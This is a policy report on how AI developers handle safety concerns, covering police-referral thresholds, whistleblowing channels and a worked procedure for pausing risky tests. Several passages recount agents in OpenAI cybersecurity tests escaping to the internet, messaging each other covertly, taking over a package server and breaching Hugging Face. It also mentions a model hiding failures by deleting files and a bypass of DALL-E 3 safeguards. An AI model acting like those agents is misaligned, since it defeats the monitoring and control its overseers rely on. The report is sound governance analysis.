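O'Leary's letter described several changes, some already made and some promised:

- OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack.
- Mental health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases.
- OpenAI would set up direct contacts with the Canadian police.
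- It would get better at detecting banned users who return, and would periodically review the thresholds in its automated systems.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the June account to the police under the new criteria. Knowing the outcome makes that conclusion easier to reach. A better test would be to have reviewers apply the criteria to a set of old cases, including this one, without telling them what happened next.

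The AI minister, Evan Solomon, soon asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the RCMP, as Osman (2026) reported on 5 March in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. OpenAI may have had reason to do this before the attack. O'Leary dated the work with experts on the criteria to "several months ago", so at least part of the change probably came while the June case was in the company's files. When a developer lowers its threshold for referral, it should review recent cases that fell just short of the old one.

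Other officials wanted reporting rules set by law. In February, Justice Minister Sean Fraser threatened legislation unless OpenAI changed its approach quickly, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called for a national threshold for reporting. When Altman apologised in April for not alerting the police, Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". In September the province announced it was suing OpenAI in California for failing to notify the police, in a statement carried by Rossland Telegraph, *Attorney General’s statement on B.C. filing legal action against OpenAI* (2026). The same week, its attorney general said she had asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks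 Criminal Code change* (2026).

Canada's federal government had introduced Bill C-34 in June. Under the bill, if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, a chatbot would have to break off the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. That duty does not include calling the police in the text published by the Parliament of Canada, though the government could add further measures by regulation. Social media companies would have to disclose their criteria for notifying the police, "if any", and how often they did so. Fines could reach 5% of global revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater, according to *Bill C-34* (2026), a summary by the law firm Torys.

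British Columbia welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province had wanted. Geist (2026) reported in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* that in November the bill was before a parliamentary committee, which planned to hold hearings from the week of the 16th.

### How many innocent people a threshold reports

Suppose a developer's systems flag a million accounts for violent content, and one in 10,000 belongs to someone who will attack people. That makes 100 dangerous users and 999,900 harmless ones. The developer can choose a strict, moderate or broad threshold for referral. These numbers are invented to illustrate the trade-off.

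| Threshold | Dangerous users it catches | Harmless users it refers by mistake | True referrals | False referrals | Share of referrals that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40% | 0.01% | 40 | 100 | 29% |
| Middling | 80% | 0.1% | 80 | 1,000 | 7% |
| Broad | 90% | 1% | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |

The broad threshold is right about 99% of harmless users, yet more than 99% of its referrals are wrong, because there are so many more harmless users than dangerous ones. In general, if *p* is the share of flagged users who are dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous users the threshold catches and *f* the share of harmless users it refers, then:

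share of referrals that are true = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

A developer that moves from the strict threshold to the middle one reports 40 more dangerous users and 900 more harmless ones, or about 23 harmless users for each dangerous one. Moving from the middle threshold to the broad one adds only ten dangerous users and another 9,000 harmless ones, or 900 for each. If the police spend four hours on each referral, those 9,000 would take 36,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 20 officers.

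Whether finding one attacker justifies 23 mistaken referrals depends on how the police respond, because discreetly checking whether someone has access to guns is much less harmful than sending armed officers to their home.

The calculation is a strong argument against sending every automated flag to the police, but a weaker defence of the June 2025 decision. By then, Van Rootselaar's account was no longer just one of a million flags, because people had read the conversations and some of them were reportedly alarmed. Suppose investigators escalate 1,000 cases and 50 of the users are dangerous. Referring all 1,000 would mean 950 mistakes, or 19 for each dangerous user, but far fewer in total than the broad threshold produces. A developer should therefore measure, as far as it can, how often its investigators' warnings are right, and use that figure to set its threshold.

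### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots things they would not post in public. The Logic pointed out that if Canada's online harms legislation covered chatbots, it would apply to much more intimate and private content than that on social media. Geist (2026), in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way*, objected to politicians' calls to use an earlier online harms bill to make companies report private chats, because the bill's drafters had deliberately avoided requiring this.

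Fines could make the problem worse. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions* argues that unclear duties and heavy penalties give AI companies every incentive to be cautious. A company that fears a fine for missing a threat would probably report more people to the police. A police visit can frighten or endanger someone who was writing fiction or was mentally ill. If users expect their chats to reach the police, some who have violent thoughts may stop mentioning them to a chatbot that could have directed them to help.

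Emily Laidlaw, a Canadian law professor, replied that a legal duty could be narrow, protecting users' privacy but requiring a report when a company was deeply concerned about someone's safety. She also thought such a law would probably not differ much from the policy OpenAI said it already had, 620 CKRM reported. That should reassure people worried about privacy, but a law that copied OpenAI's June 2025 threshold would have allowed the company to act as it did.

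Privacy is also a weaker reason not to call the police once reviewers have read the conversation. OpenAI's staff had already read Van Rootselaar's chats, so the remaining question was whether to tell the police about one person. According to paNOW, Laidlaw said the company might have been concerned about a general threat even without signs that it was imminent.

A better threshold would probably keep "credible" and drop "imminent". Someone reading chat logs can often tell whether a threat is detailed and persistent, but rarely when the person will act. The police can investigate further. OpenAI has loosened its standard of evidence for imminence, but in April 2026 it still required an imminent risk. Dropping the word would produce more false referrals, so the developer should let only trained reviewers refer cases, send the police no more of the conversation than they need, and publish the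 number of referrals each year.

### When the customer is the Pentagon

Ordinary users have to accept the policy as written, but governments can negotiate. Anthropic's policy allows the company to agree different restrictions with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate.

In early 2026 the Pentagon, which had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep it out of military contractors' work. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals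 court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation.

Anthropic kept its limits, at the risk of losing the Pentagon as a customer and much other government business. The Pentagon still had a supplier, because OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Trump's order. OpenAI's current policy also restricts mass domestic surveillance and requires human judgement over the use of force. However, OpenAI decides which national security uses to approve, and the terms may be in a contract that the public cannot read. Employees who suspect that a government customer is misusing a model cannot tell whether it has broken any rule unless they can read those terms or ask someone who has.

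## Setting up a channel for staff to report safety concerns

An engineer who suspects that a customer is misusing a model, or that her own team skipped a test, will usually tell her manager first, and often she needs to do nothing more. She needs another way to report the problem if her manager told the team to skip the test, or if she has told him twice and nothing has happened.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules for such a channel. OpenAI published its first rules in October 2024, a few months after insiders complained that its non-disclosure agreements seemed to make staff ask permission before taking a concern to a regulator. OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to bar such disclosures, according to Transformer's late 2025 article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, replaced the first text and is about four times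 as long. Anthropic published a policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy in December 2025 and revised it in February 2026. The July 2026 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy also contains commitments about this channel.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit, has been pressing every large developer to publish its whistleblowing policy. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not done so as of January. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not answer when Transformer asked whether they would. Another AI company, which AIWI's founder Karl Koch declined to name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. Microsoft promises anonymity in its safety framework, but the promise doesn't specify who would read an employee's report or how soon.

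Two laws set minimum requirements for internal reporting channels. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to let certain employees report safety concerns anonymously through an internal process. The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires employers with at least 50 workers to have an internal channel for reporting breaches of EU law, and lets each member state decide whether employers must accept anonymous reports.

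### Who may report

OpenAI's policy applies to employees, interns, agents, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. Under the policy, contractors should go to their own employer first, unless the matter involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. This instruction is in the policy's section on misconduct, so it may not apply to concerns about a model. OpenAI should make clear that it doesn't, because a staffing agency can't judge whether a model is dangerous and depends on OpenAI for business.

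Anthropic wrote its whistleblowing policy for employees and board members. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), a first reading of the December version, suggests that research partners and outside evaluators may also use the channel, though AIWI still wanted Anthropic to confirm how far this access extends.

SB 53 is the narrowest, covering only employees whose job includes dealing with critical safety risks. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility. A developer that did only what the law requires could turn away a billing-system engineer who notices an agent logging in to machines it has no reason to use. OpenAI doesn't limit its anonymous line in this way, and AIWI urges other companies to do the same.

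Developers have little reason to copy the law's limit. As with corporate fraud, the people who come across a problem may have no official duty to look for it, and a mistaken report takes only a few minutes to read. Former staff should also be able to use the channel, since some will have left because nobody listened. OpenAI already extends its protections to former employees, job applicants and suppliers in the EU, where the Directive requires it.

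### What counts as a safety report

OpenAI sorts reports into two kinds. "Misconduct" covers breaches of the law or of company policy. "AI Safety Concerns" covers any good-faith concern that a model or product could harm customers, third parties or society, even if nobody has broken a rule. Examples include weak safeguards against a known misuse and gaps in red teaming.

The label determines how a report is handled. For misconduct, investigators gather documents, interview people and decide whether someone broke a law or policy. For an AI safety concern, the Compliance team reviews the report with experts, and OpenAI specifies that this review is not a "formal investigation".

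OpenAI draws an odd line between safety concerns and misconduct. It lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern, but counts "intentional violations" of its policies on safe development and testing as misconduct. OpenAI would apparently investigate a manager who deliberately skipped a required test, but hold a review if he forgot it. The tester who reports the missing test usually can't know whether the manager skipped it on purpose. It would be simpler to investigate every report of a missed safety requirement and determine intent during the investigation.

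OpenAI's 2026 policy is still an improvement on its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024). Under the 2024 version, OpenAI referred concerns about research and launches to the teams that oversaw them, so a complaint about a launch could go to the people running it. OpenAI also asked staff not to review or investigate concerns themselves, an awkward request for people whose job is to investigate models. The main text of the 2026 policy no longer includes that request.

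Anthropic's transparency page, updated in July 2026, lists an emergency alert system for incidents involving harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Other policies, which Anthropic had not published by December 2025, cover other kinds of misconduct.

The anonymous channel is therefore narrow. Under the current Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any model it has analysed publicly. An employee could report a missed deadline as a breach. If the analysis appeared on time but she thought it badly underestimated the danger, her case would be harder to make. She could argue that it broke Anthropic's promise to be candid about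 risk, or take her disagreement to the open forum. The channel also covers less than it did before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

Anthropic now treats the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and uses a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53. California can enforce only the framework, but the public descriptions of the anonymous channel mention only the policy. Anthropic may well accept anonymous reports about both, and SB 53 requires it to accept some of them, but staff shouldn't have to guess which reports the channel covers.

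Anthropic and OpenAI also differ on informal conversations. Anthropic's policy does not treat a conversation as a report until somebody files one, while OpenAI expects managers to escalate issues promptly through its reporting routes. Anthropic's approach lets staff discuss a half-formed worry with a colleague without starting an inquiry. But a journalist who has worked extensively with whistleblowers writes in Transformer that they usually raise a concern informally, and more than once, before they try an official channel. If Anthropic's staff behave the same way, many early warnings will never appear in its records of reports. A developer could combine the two approaches by having managers ask whether an employee wants to file a report and, if she doesn't, keep a dated note of the concern.

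### Anonymity and its technical limits

A named report is easier to act on than an anonymous one, because the person handling it can call the reporter and ask questions. OpenAI's Integrity Line, a 24-hour service in place since April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026), keeps some of that benefit by letting compliance staff exchange messages with anonymous reporters. OpenAI says it cannot access the metadata that would identify them. Anthropic uses NAVEX for anonymous reports.

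Anonymous reporting systems can hide where a message came from, but its contents may still identify the author. Suppose 40 people can open a set of test results, 12 people attended the launch meeting, and only three did both. A report that mentions the results and quotes the meeting points to those three people. The company's own logs may then show which of them opened the file that week. Staff can reduce the risk by leaving out details that the reader doesn't need, but those details often make a report credible. OpenAI warns that it might not be able to investigate a report of misconduct that is too vague.

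Since software can't stop a curious manager from working out who wrote a report, the company needs a rule against trying. In 2024, OpenAI prohibited staff from trying to identify anyone who used the Integrity Line anonymously. The main text of its 2026 policy leaves out this ban, but OpenAI does limit who sees the information and promises to respect requests for anonymity. In the EU, it also promises not to share information that someone could use to deduce the reporter's identity, unless the reporter consents or the law requires it. AIWI objects that staff elsewhere can't tell whether they have the same protection. OpenAI could easily restore the 2024 ban, which would cover the gap left by its promise about metadata.

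Anonymity can also hurt the reporter later. If the company punishes her, she may have trouble showing that it knew the report was hers.

### Who receives the report

OpenAI's 2024 policy made the legal team the contact for questions and one of the main recipients of reports. Critics saw a conflict of interest, because the same lawyers would defend the company if the matter went to court. AIWI quotes the National Whistleblower Center, an American nonprofit, warning that company lawyers must act "in the best interest of the company, not the whistleblower".

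OpenAI has since put its Compliance team in charge of the Integrity Line and of reviewing reports. It also checks for conflicts of interest before assigning a misconduct report to an investigator. AIWI considers Compliance's larger role real progress, and finds that OpenAI at least partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations. But the policy doesn't explain how independent Compliance is of the legal department, human resources or the executives, so a tester can't find out, for instance, whether the head of Compliance reports to someone who has an interest in a launch going ahead.

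Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a more obvious conflict of interest. The officer receives reports of breaches, so a complaint that a model was released against the rules could reach the person who approved the release. In December 2025, reports about the officer's conduct went to Anthropic's president. By July 2026, Anthropic had committed to giving staff a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the report concerns the officer, at least one recipient will be a board member.

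On paper, that arrangement is better than OpenAI's. AIWI found no commitment in OpenAI's policy to a separate path for reports about senior leaders, although SB 53 requires one. Anthropic's policy also has a gap, because the board member could be another executive.

Some advisers would rather staff avoided internal channels altogether. AIWI recommends seeing an independent lawyer before escalating a serious concern, and cites a figure that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the Securities and Exchange Commission involved people who had first reported internally. AIWI also reports that 75% of the commission's successful cases in 2021 came from people who had gone to their employer first. If most people report internally first, most retaliation cases will involve people who did so, even if the internal route is no more dangerous. The gap between the two figures suggests some extra danger,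 but they describe different groups and can't show how much.

### Deadlines and feedback

The companies and the two laws set very different timetables.

| | First reply | Later news for the reporter | What reaches the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, misconduct | Aims for 2 business days | Update within 30 days of the report, barring extenuating circumstances; notice when resolved | Audit Committee may hear of serious allegations |
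| OpenAI, AI safety concern | No deadline | Notice when the review ends | Safety and Security Committee, if Compliance thinks it appropriate |
| Anthropic, breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy | No deadline in the July 2026 text | No schedule in the July 2026 text | Quarterly updates on all reports; prompt notice of substantiated ones that involve a material safety risk |
| SB 53 | No deadline | Monthly updates | Quarterly reports to officers and directors |
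| EU Whistleblower Directive | 7 days | Feedback within 3 months of the acknowledgement | No rule |

OpenAI's two deadlines appear only in its procedure for misconduct. An employee who reports a colleague for expense fraud can expect an answer within two business days, but there is no deadline for answering a report that a model deceives its users. AIWI also notes that OpenAI doesn't commit to the monthly updates that SB 53 requires. The company may send them anyway, but employees can't tell from the policy.

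Even the faster timetables are slow compared with a launch. If an employee had reported a problem with Astra's safeguards on the day OpenAI first publicly warned about the model, a 30-day update could have come after Astra had reached customers. A response at the Directive's three-month limit would have come too late to help.

A better deadline would be the date of the company's next hard-to-undo step, such as a launch, a large training run or wider internal use. The intake form could include a field for that date, and compliance would have to answer before it. If no such step is planned, 30 days is probably fine.

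The reporter also needs a short written answer with reasons, which would let her correct a misunderstanding or accept that she was wrong. OpenAI promises to explain the outcome of misconduct cases as openly as privacy and the law allow. For safety concerns raised anonymously, it promises to follow up and to tell the reporter when the review has ended, and it cautions that not everyone will be completely satisfied. That caution is fair because experts disagree, but a reporter can't tell from a notice that the review is over whether anyone understood her point. AIWI also notes that the policy doesn't mention appeals.

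OpenAI may also contact people who reported a concern 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes to ask whether they have suffered retaliation. It does this for certain kinds of concern, and its examples are retaliation, discrimination, harassment and a hostile workplace. It should probably add safety concerns to that list, especially after it fired AI safety researchers in October 2026. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports the researchers' claim that the dismissals would make safety staff afraid to speak up.

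### Access to the board

Anthropic's board hears about every report of a possible breach, including those the company found to be baseless. This is the strongest feature of its policy. If five people complain about the same team in a year and management dismisses each complaint, the directors can still see the pattern. Anthropic also promises to document each report and its findings, so the directors can ask for those records.

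OpenAI's Compliance team may take a safety concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. It may also take the concern no further if it concludes that the right people have already made the decision. The published policy does not provide for regular reports to the board, although SB 53 requires developers to inform officers and directors every quarter about concerns raised through the anonymous process. OpenAI may make such reports without mentioning them in the policy.

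At both companies, employees' concerns mostly reach the board in someone else's summary. A director who reads "one concern about testing, not substantiated" will not learn that it came from the person who ran the test. A company could let an employee send her own account to a non-executive director if she still thinks the danger is serious after management has answered. Few people would use this option, and only after hearing from management, so the directors would not have to sort through every complaint.

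### Risks that break no rule

The critics' main complaint is that the gravest risks from AI may not break any law or rule. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees who signed the 2024 open letter made this point about the law. Sayidali and colleagues, who include AIWI's Koch, explain that ordinary whistleblower statutes protect people who report violations, but the dangers the employees feared were not yet illegal. SB 53 goes further by protecting some warnings about danger, but only if the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Iskander Haykel, an analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that even a law about dangers to public health might not clearly cover more exotic risks, such as a highly persuasive AI system.

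A narrow channel can exclude concerns like those about the flattering GPT-4o update. The testers who thought the model felt slightly off had no broken rule to cite and had seen nothing to suggest a risk of 50 deaths. They would have had trouble using a channel limited to breaches of a safety framework, like Anthropic's anonymous one. OpenAI's current definition of an AI safety concern would easily have covered what they noticed.

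OpenAI argues that these questions are usually best discussed during ordinary work, because judging them is "a high context endeavor". It also asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether the people who made it acted in good faith, reasoned soundly and debated it properly. If so, disagreement alone doesn't mean something has gone wrong.

Someone who specializes in investigating expenses fraud can't tell whether a model's score on a deception test is alarming, but the company's researchers probably can. If every disagreement about a launch led to interviews and document requests, staff might argue less freely. According to Transformer, executives also worry that broad protection for staff who raise concerns could make a company unmanageable or give them an excuse to release trade secrets.

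Ordinary discussion, though, takes place among people with a launch date to meet. An employee who turns to the formal channel has often already lost the argument there. OpenAI's review may not reopen it, because its stated aim is to find out whether the right decision-makers have decided, or are deciding, on the basis of sufficient information. If someone had reported the GPT-4o update under this policy, the review might well have found no problem, because the people who approved the launch already knew about the testers' unease. Such a review can catch a result that someone hid from the decision-makers, but it can easily miss a bad judgement by people who had all the information.

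OpenAI may have narrowed the gap since. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, sets out how the company tracks, investigates and discloses cases of misaligned behaviour. It came with six reports on models that had behaved in unexpected or worrying ways over the previous six months. An employee who sees a model deceive its users now has better grounds to expect an investigation. The framework would be less useful to an employee worried that a model has too much knowledge about making explosives, if the model shows no misaligned behaviour.

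A developer can accept OpenAI's argument for expert discussion and still offer staff more than a check on who made the decision. If a tester reports that a model deletes files to hide its failures, compliance staff can check whether the person approving the launch saw her results, which takes no technical skill. A researcher not involved in the launch can then write a one-page assessment of whether the results are alarming, and the tester can read it before the model is released.

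## Deciding what to do about a report

OpenAI and Anthropic do a better job of explaining who receives a safety report than how someone decides to stop a test or a launch because of it.

In an invented case, a tester is checking the settings for a cybersecurity test of an unreleased model on Monday morning. The test is due to start at 9 a.m. on Thursday, and the model's agents will be able to run code and fetch software from a package server. The tester notices that the company's monitoring system doesn't cover the machines the agents will use. The test lead tells her that the environment is sealed and that there is no time to change anything, so she files a safety report.

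1. Acknowledge the report. Within an hour, a case handler in compliance sends her a name to contact and a time for the decision, noon on Wednesday. That leaves most of a day for an appeal.
2. Check for conflicts of interest. The handler would normally get technical advice from the test lead's deputy and a decision from the vice-president responsible for the launch. Both have a stake in starting on time, so the handler asks a researcher from another team to check the facts and the head of security to decide.
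3. Rate severity and urgency. Severity is how bad the harm could be if the tester is right, and urgency is how soon the company will do something it can't easily undo. Agents that are good at hacking could damage other organisations, and the test starts in three days, so the handler rates both as high. The handler doesn't lower the rating because the tester might be mistaken, since nobody has checked yet.
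4. Preserve the evidence. The handler saves dated copies of the settings, the list of monitored machines and the tester's messages to the test lead. Otherwise someone could correct the settings on Tuesday, and she would seem to have imagined the problem.
5. Contain the danger. The handler locks the test so that only the head of security can start it. This costs nothing before Thursday. If the test were already running, the handler would need the authority to pause it, including at night.
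6. Find the facts. By Tuesday evening, the researcher has confirmed that monitoring is missing and that the package server can reach the internet. The test won't work without that server. Engineers can add monitoring by Monday.
7. Decide. The head of security can let the test start on Thursday or hold it for four days. He holds it.
8. Record the reasons. He writes a page setting out the evidence, his estimates, where they came from and why he chose to wait. He would have to write the same page if he let the test go ahead.
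9. Tell the reporter. The tester gets the page by noon on Wednesday and can correct anything he has misunderstood.
10. Allow an appeal. If he had refused to hold the test, she could have appealed to a senior researcher or a director outside the launch team, and the lock would have stayed on until that person answered. The test lead can appeal against the delay in the same way.

The handler can finish the first five steps on Monday, before anyone knows whether the tester is right. Most reports need less work than this, and the handler can use the two ratings to decide how much.

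| | Hard-to-undo step within a week | No such step planned |
|---|---|---|
| Could seriously harm people outside the company | Lock the step today and decide before it is due | Check today whether a model already in use has the same fault; decide within 30 days |
| Could do only minor harm | Decide before the step, without a lock | Ordinary review within 30 days |

### A rule for holding the test

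The head of security could compare the harm that a delay would probably prevent with what the delay would cost. Let *p* be the chance that the unmonitored test causes harm, *s* the share of that harm that the delay would prevent, *H* the size of the harm in dollars and *C* the cost of the delay. He should hold the test if:

*p* × *s* × *H* > *C*

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agents escape and do $100 million of damage, and that monitoring would prevent 60% of that expected harm. Delaying the test to add monitoring would then prevent $600,000 of expected harm. If each day of delay costs $100,000, a four-day delay costs $400,000, so delaying is the better choice. These numbers are invented, and small changes to them can reverse the answer.

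| | *p* | *s* | *H* | Expected harm prevented | *C* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1% | 60% | $100 million | $600,000 | $400,000 | Hold |
| Harm half as likely | 0.5% | 60% | $100 million | $300,000 | $400,000 | Proceed |
| Monitoring catches little | 1% | 20% | $100 million | $200,000 | $400,000 | Proceed |
| Harm rarer but much worse | 0.1% | 60% | $1 billion | $600,000 | $400,000 | Hold |
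| Monitoring takes two weeks to add | 1% | 60% | $100 million | $600,000 | $1.4 million | Proceed |

In the starting case, the answer changes when *p* falls below *C*/(*sH*), which is 1 in 150. Nobody can reliably tell a 1-in-100 chance from a 1-in-200 chance that a new model will escape, so the head of security could reach either answer with figures that look reasonable. The rule is still useful because he has to state the figure he relied on, and someone else can then challenge it.

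It also shows how little certainty he needs. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, had criticised one of the company's blog posts for seeming to require "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before acting on a concern. In the invented case, the tester would only need to show that the chance of harm is above 1 in 150.

The value of *s* depends on what the company does with the delay. If the test starts on Monday still without monitoring, the delay has prevented nothing. The company also has to act on what the monitoring finds. OpenAI believes the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before its agents breached Hugging Face. But another monitoring tool had already raised an alert on 27 June, about two weeks before the breach. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test,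 and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

### Who pays for the harm, and who pays for the delay

The rule gives a bad answer if the company counts only its own losses. Suppose other organisations would bear $90 million of the $100 million in damage, and the developer would lose $10 million through lawsuits and lost customers. Delaying the test would prevent only $60,000 of the company's own expected losses and cost it $400,000, so the rule would tell it to proceed, even though it should delay when everyone's losses are counted.

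If *k* is the share of the harm that falls on the company, a company that looks after only itself will hold the test when:

*p* > *C*/(*ksH*)

With *k* at 10%, waiting is better for the company only if the chance of harm exceeds 1 in 15. For everyone together, waiting is better once the chance exceeds 1 in 150. If the chance is between 1 in 150 and 1 in 15, a manager can correctly calculate what is best for the company and still make the wrong decision for everybody else.

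The company may also overstate the cost of delay. If $300,000 of the $400,000 is sales lost to a competitor, the competitor gains that money and customers still get a product. The cost to society is then closer to $100,000, which lowers the threshold to 1 in 600.

Sometimes a company makes a report harder to act on by promising a launch date. Members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressure to fit tests for catastrophic risks into a single week in 2024 so that GPT-4o could launch in May, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, a summary of a *Washington Post* story. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began, so anyone who found a problem that week would have had to argue for cancelling the party as well as delaying the launch.

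Delay can also hurt outsiders. A cybersecurity test is itself a safety measure, and postponing it means the company learns later what its model can do. The company should count this as a harm to the public, not as a reason to protect the launch date.

The simplest correction is to count harm to outsiders in full and have different people make the estimates. The launch team knows most about the cost of delay, so it can supply *C*. Someone with no stake in the launch should supply the other three figures. When that person's range of estimates includes the tipping point, as it often will, the company should probably run the test if the delay is only a few days. A delay of several months would need better evidence.

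### The warnings about OpenAI's tests

The invented case resembles a real one. In September 2026 the *New York Times* reported that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face incident that tests were poorly monitored. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast.

Other insiders have described the same gap. Four people familiar with OpenAI's training procedures told Reuters that the company often ran several evaluations at once and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. According to The Decoder's summary, the models under evaluation ran on a separate system that was not monitored by default.

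The executives' reported answer covers only *C* in the rule. Speed might have been a fair reason to carry on if they had also judged the danger to be small. But an employee who is told only that the tests must move fast can't tell whether anyone has considered the danger, and has nothing to correct or appeal against.

OpenAI's fullest public account of its missed signals is its technical report on the incident, published a month before the *Times* story. OpenAI writes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to an earlier response. These signals came from the agents' behaviour, and one example shows how a warning can get lost without anyone rejecting it. The internal team that noticed agents going online in late May had also seen them leaving each other messages. In early July, responders found that agents had taken over the package server, took it offline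 and fixed several faults. The leaders in charge of incident response still didn't understand the significance of the messages when the cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

A case handler with a single log of reports might have connected the two. Before restarting the tests, someone could have searched it for mentions of the package server and found what the other team saw in May.

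OpenAI is adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its incident response plan. The procedure will define which behaviours staff must escalate, such as attempts to get round a boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents, and set a response for each level of severity. It will also clarify who can pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart. OpenAI is also building a way to end a test automatically if the people paged don't respond quickly.

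These are sensible changes, but they might not have helped the two employees. The procedure starts when a monitor or an employee detects misaligned behaviour, but the two employees were warning that nobody would be watching if such behaviour occurred. OpenAI should treat missing monitoring as a reason to escalate by itself.

### Years of warnings about security

Five people told Reuters that OpenAI staff had been raising security concerns with top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022 (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, AsiaOne, 2026). Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with competitors such as Google and Anthropic than about security.

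The employees complained that OpenAI kept most of its code in one repository, where anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. They argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get hold of sensitive information fairly easily. The repository's size may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search that much material. A company that rejected the warning in 2022 would therefore have had good reason to reconsider it later, even if nothing had gone wrong. Whoever turns down a report should write down what would change their decision and set a date to check whether any of it has happened.

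OpenAI disputes part of this account. It told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository doesn't contain the model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Asked about the claim that management had not acted, spokesperson Elana Widmann said OpenAI invests heavily in security and its recent actions show the programme "identifying risks and responding decisively". One of Reuters' sources said that in August a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on security infrastructure. That is a large commitment, but it came after the Hugging Face incident and years after the first warnings.

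The story appeared after federal agents charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. He has pleaded not guilty. Several former employees said they weren't surprised, but the device is weak evidence for their complaint, because tighter control of the code would not have stopped someone from hiding it there. A more relevant allegation, made in a court filing, is that the engineer used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

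### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

In December 2023 Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, found that he could bypass the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind Microsoft's image generator, and make it produce violent and sexualised pictures. He did not work on the product. Microsoft told him to report the problem to OpenAI. When he got no answer, he posted an open letter on LinkedIn, which he took down after Microsoft's lawyers told him to.

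Jones wrote to members of Congress in January 2024. In March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board, saying he had repeatedly urged the company to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards. Microsoft replied that it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and had internal channels for them. OpenAI had said earlier that it investigated his report and found that his technique did not bypass its safety systems.

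Within days of CNBC's coverage of the March letters, Microsoft blocked several of the prompts that had produced the worst pictures. It kept the tool on sale, and CNBC found that other prompts still produced violent images. This partial fix came about three months after Jones's first report, and only once the press was involved.

Microsoft's first mistake was to send the employee to OpenAI, its supplier. OpenAI could judge whether its model had a fault, but only Microsoft could decide whether to keep offering its product. The company that offers a product should make that decision, and it should ask the supplier for facts itself rather than leave an employee to take the report from one company to the other.

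### Judging a refusal fairly

People hear about the warnings that came true. A company that takes reports seriously will also receive many that come to nothing, and it will be right to turn some of them down. Suppose it turns down 100 reports, each with a 0.5% chance of ending in harm. With the other figures from the starting case, the rule supports each refusal. The chance that at least one ends in harm is still 1 − 0.995<sup>100</sup>, or about 39%. If one does, a journalist could truthfully write that the company had ignored a warning.

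A bad decision can also turn out well by luck. A manager who dismisses a 5% chance of disaster will avoid disaster 19 times out of 20, and may come to think of the people who raise concerns as alarmists. An outsider who judges managers only by outcomes will therefore blame some careful ones and overlook most of the reckless ones.

To judge a refusal, the outsider needs a file that the company completed at the time:

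- the report in the employee's own words, with its date
- the evidence that the decision-maker had, and what nobody had checked
- the estimates of the chance and size of the harm and the cost of delay, with the name of whoever supplied each
- the name of the person who decided, and any stake that person had in the launch
- the reasons, what would have changed the decision, and any appeal

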